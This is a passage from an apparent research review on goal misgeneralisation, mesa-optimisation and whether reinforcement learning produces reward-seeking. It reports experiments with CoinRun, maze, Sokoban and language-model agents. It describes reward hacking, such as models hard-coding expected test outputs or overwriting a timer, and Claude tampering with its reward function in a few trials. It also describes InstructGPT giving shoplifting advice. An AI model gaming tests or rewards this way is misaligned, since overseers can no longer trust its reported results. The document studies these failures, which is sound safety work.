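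For any path, there is a device that can produce it, but there are so many possible devices that each may have only a tiny prior probability. If one simple goal predicts a long series of moves, the agent explanation is more probable than the device explanation. The same calculation shows which goal is likely, since the probability of a goal $R$ given the path $\tau$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

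Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid of squares, where a policy could move up, down, left or right. The candidate goals were simply the accessible squares, with a reward of 1 for being on the right one. They took a policy that reached a fixed goal from a fixed start, and compared three ways in which it might behave when something moved:

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
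|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the original layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit. The policy that got stuck had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, which is a capability failure. Neither explanation fitted it well, though the device explanation fitted slightly better. The policy that went to the old location was as clearly an agent as the one that always reached the goal, and only the reward distinguishes them.

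The check shows that the definition works when researchers can list every candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments sensible prior probabilities are hard to choose, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. For their video-game experiments, they suggested a plausible goal for each agent instead of calculating probabilities.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without rewards. Theirs relies on two ideas:

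- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. The tuning may be a better prompt or a little extra training.
- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of what the intended goal requires in a new setting, but behaves there in a way that fits some other goal instead. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire it. To exclude empty goals, like a bottle cap's "goal" of keeping water in the bottle, Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the model scored close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

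Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it is vague about how much tuning counts as quick. But under their account, unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, a problem is a capability failure if the system couldn't have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, even if it was competently doing something else.

### Where the definitions disagree

Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. The training data contain evidence that the lamp is what matters, because the reward arrives when it lights and not when the agent presses the button. But training evaluates the two agents by their actions,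 which are identical.

Under the structural definition, the two agents already have different goals if each searches for actions, because one ranks its options by button presses and the other by light. An agent that presses whenever it sees the button, without comparing options, has no mesa-objective.

Under a behavioural definition, training can't distinguish the agents. Suppose the developers disconnect the button, move it across the room and install a wall switch that works the lamp. An agent finds the button and keeps pressing it in the dark. Langosco and colleagues' definition would probably count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is low and "press the button" explains the agent's route well. If the button had stayed where it was, a simple device that always presses would have explained the behaviour about equally well. For Shah and colleagues, it also matters whether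 the agent could quickly learn to use the switch. If it would have to learn this from scratch, they would call this a capability failure.

InstructGPT's shoplifting advice is a harder case, since it came from a real language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI fine-tuned to make InstructGPT, responded to the same question with more questions, such as "How can I get away with murder?" Fine-tuning had clearly made InstructGPT better at giving informative answers. But the advice alone doesn't show that the model searches for outputs that satisfy an internal objective, so the structural definition can't yet be applied to it.

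The behavioural definitions depend on what the training signal rewarded. Langosco and colleagues count an answer as goal misgeneralisation only if it gets low reward, so if most raters would have preferred the tips to a refusal, the answer wouldn't qualify, however harmful it was. Shah and colleagues' definition has the same difficulty, because it treats the scoring function used in training as the intended goal. If the raters were split, a reward model trained on their choices might slightly favour either answer. A small change in who did the rating could then turn the same advice from reward hacking into goal misgeneralisation, even though it failed by the standard of what OpenAI wanted in both cases.

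A system may also contain more than one candidate for its goal. Many reinforcement learning agents have two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found one agent whose critic assigned the highest value to reaching a wall, but whose actor carried on through the wall whenever it could. On either behavioural definition, the agent's goal is the one that fits the actor's movements, regardless of the critic's estimates.

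Under the structural definition, whether the agent has learned a goal of its own depends on how it uses its critic. If the agent chose each move by searching for positions that the critic rated highly, the critic would supply the mesa-objective. If the critic only helps in training and the actor then works alone, the critic's estimates are a record of what influenced the actor, and the actor may have no explicit objective. Researchers who find something inside a network that looks like a goal therefore also have to show that it controls what the system does.

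Langosco and colleagues treat mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation as separate problems and don't claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimisation. A network can misgeneralise without running a search. A mesa-optimiser can also have the right objective but pursue it by bad means, as when a prediction system influences events to make its forecasts come true.

### Whether training produces a desire for reward

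Reward itself is one goal that could fit the training. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would do well on any reward function, and many discussions of AI risk have assumed that capable systems trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an influential essay, disputes this assumption. It defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The essay concerns training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a built-in model of the environment.

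Turner's argument starts from the observation that reward in training makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which are those for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it still has no obvious motive to press the button itself, because nothing has yet strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. It may even have a motive to avoid pressing it, because if doing so would make the robot care about buttons, less rubbish would end up in the bin.

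Turner rejects the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that seek reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who care mainly about passing on their genes, and it didn't. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching something red in the maze with red doors.

Theorems show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that they don't apply to realistic agents, because they require the agent to explore far too much. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a person can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it, however rewarding it would be.

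In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano objected that a system that understands the world well would do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Christiano argued that task completion and reward differ even in ordinary training, unless developers take extraordinary care to make the reward perfect. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out which action would get the highest rating. Christiano also doubted the comparison with people, since human brains seem to do much more than reinforcement learning.

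Steve Byrnes took a position between the two. He argued that if reward and task completion go together in an agent's early experience, the agent may come to value either or both. An agent that values the task and understands its situation might then avoid experiences that would change its values. Byrnes would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" try to maximise reward to "won't necessarily" do so. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought it already contained the basic point. Turner replied that the paper still called the reward function an objective, when the function is better understood as something that shapes the network. Van Merwijk considered this a difference in terminology.

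Others think that Turner's argument applies to too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a LessWrong question, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner acknowledges in the essay that the choice of algorithm and pretraining might each affect the conclusion.

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and some readers took this as evidence that the models wanted reward. Turner disagreed in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended solution to the task, which isn't the same as valuing the reward signal. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.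 This is good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but a model could also pursue reward without tampering. Turner knew of no reliable way to test for that, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) similarly distinguishes training that reinforces bad behaviour because it scores well from a model cheating on a task described in its instructions. A model in ordinary use can cheat even though it will get no reward, so cheating alone doesn't show that it wants reward. A commenter on Turner's follow-up suggested that OpenAI's model o3 has a weaker goal, something like solving the task by whatever standard seems to count. That goal is closer to the reward than to what the user wants, and might cause similar problems in a more capable system.

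The two kinds of cheating can be hard to tell apart. Another commenter mentioned a model that had to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Byrnes regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function. On that view, the model falsified the measurement but did not change the reward function.

Turner also withdrew part of the original argument. In 2022, it seemed that an agent would develop other goals before it knew what reward was. But language models learn about reward from text during pretraining, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. The more modest claim that training on reward doesn't by definition create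 a desire for reward has held up best. Whether it does in a particular system is an empirical question.

### Looking for goals inside small networks

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, may be able to distinguish between goals that produce the same observed behaviour. Researchers have made some progress with networks that play simple games.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when choosing a move, for the same maze with and without cheese. The difference between the two sets of activations is a "cheese vector". When the researchers subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the mouse ignored the cheese.

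They made a second vector in a similar way, by comparing a maze that has a path to the extreme top right with the original maze. Adding it made the mouse more strongly attracted to the top right corner. The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give that corner. An attraction to the corner would fit Langosco and colleagues' finding that maze agents trained with the cheese always in that corner kept going there after the cheese had moved.

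A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that the vector encodes "there is cheese here" rather than "get cheese". Removing such a signal would make any network ignore the cheese, even one that reacts to what it sees without representing a goal. The corner vector often worked across mazes, so it is a better candidate for something like a goal. Neither result shows that the network compares possible routes.

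The evidence for planning is better in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The network had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game, but it had a memory laid out like the board and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

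Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One kind of probe predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would later push a box off the square, and which way. Probes given the network's memory at a single square did far better than similar probes given only the board.

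Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. The plans the probes decoded became more accurate over those rounds.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans to test whether it used them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally the agent took the short one. They then altered its memory to mark the short route as one it would never use, and added a marker pointing along the long route. The agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending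 on which of the network's three layers they changed, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. For pushing boxes, the rates for the three layers were 56, 73 and 81 per cent, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent after random changes.

This is strong evidence that the network represents future actions and that these representations guide what it does. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples where the network seems to start on a blocked or poor route and then switch to a better one. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

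Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicit objective as well as a search, but the Sokoban probes detect the network's plans, not a standard for choosing between them. The network might score plans by how many boxes reach targets, or it might have learned a procedure that extends routes between boxes and targets and discards the blocked ones, without representing any overall score. The interventions don't distinguish these possibilities, since they made the agent take a longer route to solve the same puzzle. A more direct test would be to find a representation of the network's goal, change only that, and see whether the network makes new plans to match.

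## Experiments in which agents competently pursued the wrong goal

Researchers can show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, in the behavioural sense, without looking inside its network. They train it in an environment where two goals require the same actions, then test it in one where the goals require different actions. It is harder to rule out other explanations, since the new environment may have confused the agent, or the agent may be pursuing another goal that nobody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents, and Shah and colleagues added several more, including one on a language model.

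### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, giving them only the screen image as input. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

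An agent that dies or gets stuck also misses the coin, so Langosco and colleagues counted those capability failures separately. They also estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident by measuring how often it ran into an invisible one. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the coin seems to have influenced their behavior somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Over 10 training runs, their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

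When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and higher percentages helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level even though the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth. The network could therefore learn the intended goal, and the reward had been correct all along. Nothing in the original levels required the agents to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

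The result would also make sense if the agents' goal was to reach the tall wall next to the coin, rather than to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

This agent's actor ran through the wall, but its critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause trouble even if the critic had learned the correct values, because the actor might still have learned something else.

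The agents may also have ignored the coin because their networks had never learned to detect it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence for this. The researchers reproduced the CoinRun failure and ran the agent on 1,000 test levels, letting an expert agent take over whenever the first agent became uncertain which action to choose. The expert rarely took over when the agent met a coin in the middle of a level. Most takeovers happened at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin.

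Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image, and called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the image. It called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin visible and 13.4 per cent without one, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues think this suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect because many coins in these levels were on ledges, so the second helper may have ignored information about coins if ledges were a good enough cue.

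If they are right, the usual description of CoinRun needs qualifying. An agent that can't tell a coin from the background hasn't chosen the end of the level over the coin. Its behaviour would still count as goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it might be a capability failure, because an agent that first had to learn to see coins might not learn to pursue them quickly. The result with 2 per cent of levels doesn't settle this, because those agents encountered misplaced coins throughout training.

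### Cheese in the corner

In the second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The standard version puts the cheese anywhere, but Langosco and colleagues always put it in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it after training, the mouse still navigated to the corner and ignored the cheese. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a square region around the corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in the test, but they still favoured the corner unless the region was quite large. This was somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward once the cheese moved around during training.

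*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region. The researchers chose mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 per cent of mazes.

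The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. That distance shouldn't matter to an efficient cheese-seeker, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Seeing cheese nearby seems to have made the agent more likely to pursue it.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one clearly registered the object it sometimes ignored. Of the 128 channels at that stage of the network's processing, the researchers found 11 that tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single value in one channel often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

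This agent had therefore learned something of both "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", and its surroundings affected which one it followed. Agents trained with the cheese in a single corner square or a 2-by-2 region didn't pursue cheese outside the corner area, so they were closer to having learned only "go to the corner".

### A yellow line or a yellow gem

In CoinRun and the first maze, the wrong goal was a place or a direction. To rule out position as a cue, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a second maze to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location. They then gave it mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time over 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line on the way. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether the agent learned the wrong goal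 depends on which of these the developers wanted.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the original experiment was weak evidence that such agents care more about colour than shape. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent gets it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. In many trials, the agent may have gone for the gem because it could see no other object.

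To fix this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and had exactly matching colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determined each network's starting parameters and training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line.

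The likely reason is that the agent receives each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line through either channel. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green channel should go for the line, while one that relies on the red channel should go for the gem, because the green line doesn't show up in that channel. In tests on plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their choices accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

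This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contained any information. They expected no misgeneralisation, but given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split roughly evenly, and the researchers didn't know why. The failure still occurs in the better-controlled experiment, but the results contradict the idea that it reveals a general preference for colour over shape, since the same training produced agents with different preferences.

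### Keys that open nothing

Keys and Chests, another game from Langosco and colleagues, tests whether an agent can come to value something that was only a means to the reward. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and the test reversed that ratio.

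The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. This lowered its score because later rewards counted for less. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode in that corner with chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from than chests because the agent came across them more often on the way to a reward.

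The agent is good at finding keys, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation. Its pursuit of the key pictured in its inventory fits a drive to collect keys, but it is also partly a capability failure, because the agent already holds that key and has misread the screen.

### How many varied levels are enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used three new games to test whether a few unusual training examples will always fix the problem, as the 2 per cent result from CoinRun could suggest. Two were versions of the cheese maze and Keys and Chests. The third tested whether a mouse trained with the cheese nearly always on a dish would later go to an empty dish.

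They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents did well on ordinary levels and pursued the wrong goal competently in the test, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their behaviour.

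A short calculation shows why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal is still perfect in all the other levels, and can lose at most 1 in each of the exceptions. Compared with the best policy $\pi^*$, its average shortfall in training is therefore

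$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{wrong}}) \le \alpha$$

Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce the wrong policy. For example, if training gets within 5 per cent of the best score and 2 per cent of levels are exceptions, the resulting agent could be one that ignores every exception. That agent may do very badly if most of the levels it meets later are exceptions.

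Abdel Sadek and colleagues present this as a proof that misgeneralisation is possible. It doesn't predict whether a given agent will misgeneralise or explain why the thresholds differed so much between games. CoinRun, the corner maze and the dish maze differ in too many ways to isolate the cause by comparing them, and Langosco and colleagues didn't try shares of varied levels between zero and 2 per cent. In practice, no single percentage of varied levels is safe for every task. Training methods that prioritise the levels where an agent falls furthest short usually needed fewer varied levels.

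### Agents that changed their own circumstances

In all these tests, the researchers rearranged the environment themselves. Shah and colleagues built two small environments in which the agent's own success caused the change.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 board earns a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields earn no points, so the best plan is to collect them while monsters remain and then concentrate on apples.

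Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. Later in the test episodes, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their behaviour fell between collecting shields at all times and collecting them only when needed.

The difficulty of the longer episodes doesn't seem to explain why the agents trained on 25-step episodes failed. They were still skilful at getting shields, and agents trained on 100-step episodes did almost exactly as well over 200 steps as agents trained on the full length. Once the monsters were gone, the 100-step agents picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random. They had experienced a world without monsters during training, which the 25-step agents mostly hadn't. The shorter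 training did contain relevant information, since the agents ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield, but that information made too little difference to their scores.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops down on a board that holds up to 10 trees, and it learns continuously in a world that never resets. When fewer than 10 trees remain, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

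$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+10)}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of trees left. With the values that Shah and colleagues used, $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$ and $r_{\max} = 0.3$, the chance is about 22 per cent with five trees left and 9 per cent with one. With none left, it is one in a million. An agent does best if it leaves most of the trees standing.

At first the agent chopped so clumsily that the board was usually full of trees, and every improvement in chopping earned it more reward. Once it was good enough, it chopped down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could never recover.

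To check that the agent hadn't cleared the trees just by wandering aimlessly, the researchers tested saved versions of it on boards with different numbers of trees. Versions saved around the time of the collapse pursued trees more actively than a random agent would, even when only one to three were left. This supports describing the agent as having the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible. But an agent that hasn't yet learned about scarcity will behave the same way, and this one did eventually learn. The example is most useful as a warning about systems that learn while in use, because a mistake like this may do permanent damage before any feedback can correct it.

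### A language model that asked for numbers it had

Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$. The computer was supposed to ask for the value of any unknown variable and give the answer once it had them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. These examples served as training data, though they didn't change the model's parameters.

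Gopher then got expressions with zero to three unknowns. It generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied with 6, it answered 8.

The correct answer shows that Gopher could do the sum. The results with one and three unknowns rule out the simplest kind of copying, because a model that had learned "ask two questions, then answer" would have gone wrong there too. Gopher's behaviour fits the rule "ask at least one question before answering". Shah and colleagues call this the misgeneralised goal, which it is under their behavioural definition. It may be more natural to say that Gopher was continuing a pattern, since none of the examples gave an answer first.

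### Following the wrong partner

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is an agent that DeepMind had trained for another purpose. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) wanted to train agents that could pick up a skill by watching someone else do it. Their agent moves through a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles, and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses some for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the correct order. The partner sometimes disappeared, so the agent also had to remember what it had seen.

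Shah and colleagues replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next, losing more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to tell that something was wrong. Ideally it would have stopped following the anti-expert after the first penalties and looked for the correct order by trial and error.

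In a second test, Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down. The agent became confused, got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it had crossed difficult terrain and kept up with its partner. That competent failure was also worse, because it incurred penalties that an agent avoids by doing nothing.

An earlier account of the agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), helps to explain why it was so loyal. The researchers used a score for how much the agent gained from its partner:

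$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

$E$ is the expert's result. The $A$ terms are the agent's results with the expert present throughout, absent, or present only for the first half. An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0, one that only follows scores about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers scores about 1.

In a small, flat world, the score rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow and approached 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell back towards 0 because the agent had learned to discover the order by itself. To prevent that last step, the researchers made the tasks harder whenever the score passed a threshold, so that the partner remained worth following. They also trained the network to predict where its partner was. Following was not itself rewarded, but much of the training encouraged the agent to depend on a partner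 that was always right.

This history also makes it uncertain how much the agent could have done alone. A comparison agent trained without any expert failed to solve even part of the task, which the researchers took as a sign that finding the order by exploration was very hard. If the final agent couldn't explore effectively either, abandoning the anti-expert would have spared it the penalties but might not have earned it much reward. Following the anti-expert into repeated penalties is still a failure of the goal, because standing still would have been better.

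### Built to fail or found by chance

Most of these failures were deliberate demonstrations. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the corner and changed the ratio of keys to chests because they expected the agents to fail. CoinRun is a partial exception, because its ordinary levels already had the coin at the far right and the researchers only had to add the test. Shah and colleagues designed the monster, tree and arithmetic examples. They list only two of their main examples as found "in the wild". One is the agent that followed its partner, and the other is InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, which may not be goal misgeneralisation.

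Similar cases have arisen by accident in medical imaging. One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another, trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to diagnose it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. But it is a stretch to say that a classifier has the goal of finding rulers, and these errors are more commonly described as spurious correlations.

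In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on answers from two invented characters. Each multiple-choice question was labeled A or B. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

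The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. The questions were the same apart from the label, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the drop. In another version, the unhelpful character gave the option after the correct one instead of refusing, which is closer to competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Training on one label again harmed performance on the other.

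Barzdukas and colleagues say that natural failures may not look much like this, and they offer their models as existence proofs and as material for testing safety methods. They found the same basic pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters. That doesn't show that larger models are equally prone to it, because the researchers had put both behaviours into each model before reinforcement learning.

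We don't know how often goal misgeneralisation occurs in systems that nobody designed to fail, because a rate can't be estimated from chosen examples. None of these experiments measures the effect of network size alone on the risk. The maze agents had about 3.5 million parameters, and the arithmetic test used one size of Gopher. For a more systematic approach, Shah and colleagues suggested taking the features that never varied in training, changing them one at a time, and counting how many of the changes lead a system to pursue the wrong goal.

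Such a count would also need many training runs, because some failures appear in very few of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. In the test, only one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a large model once has no comparable way to tell whether that run is unusual.

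## Which of the goals that fit the training a system acquires

Agents trained on the same task with the same reward can still develop different preferences. The reward rules out some goals but usually leaves many possible, and chance and inductive bias determine which one a system acquires. There are several reasons to expect that the acquired goal will often be a proxy for the intended one.

One reason to expect a system to acquire an unintended goal is that more of them fit the training. If training can't distinguish between a hundred goals, at least ninety-nine of them are unintended. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in such training will be pseudo-aligned. But a simple count treats every goal as equally likely, which can't be right. In the maze with red doors, "reach a door unless there is a piano in the maze" also fits the training, and so do endless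 variations, but nobody expects an agent to learn any of them. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) likewise objected that counting arguments are invalid without an account of which solutions neural networks favour.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, even when nothing in the training penalises complicated ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that nobody designed the algorithms to have this bias, and that researchers still can't fully explain why it helps networks do well on new data. It usually does help, but the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the developers intended.

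Hubinger and colleagues expect that the intended goal often won't be the simplest one that fits the training, because there are so many unintended goals that some are likely to be simpler. Suppose the length of a goal's description, in bits, measures how hard the goal is to learn. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, about a million other goals have shorter descriptions, and each further bit doubles that number. Most of these would fail in training, but to eliminate the rest, developers would need to include situations where each one leads to the wrong behaviour.

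A rule that is simple for a network may be one that no person would consider. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. The questions and answers were all accurate, so the reward was never wrong. But choosing A was much easier than solving each problem and received the same reward. The model learned to choose by position, and its choices no longer matched its reasoning.

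A proxy may also be easier to learn because the agent achieves it more often than the intended goal, which Langosco and colleagues describe as the proxy being "denser". An agent that learns by trial and error learns little from a reward it rarely reaches, but it may pass the same landmark or pick up the same kind of object many times on the way. Langosco and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and others that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy for it. For such agents, pursuing the proxy can be the better strategy, at least while conditions stay the same.

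Hubinger and colleagues offer a related explanation, that proxies save computation when the system is running. People who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury all serve that end. A child would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. If training has already made the proxies part of the agent's goals, the agent can skip this reasoning and use its computing power to make better plans.

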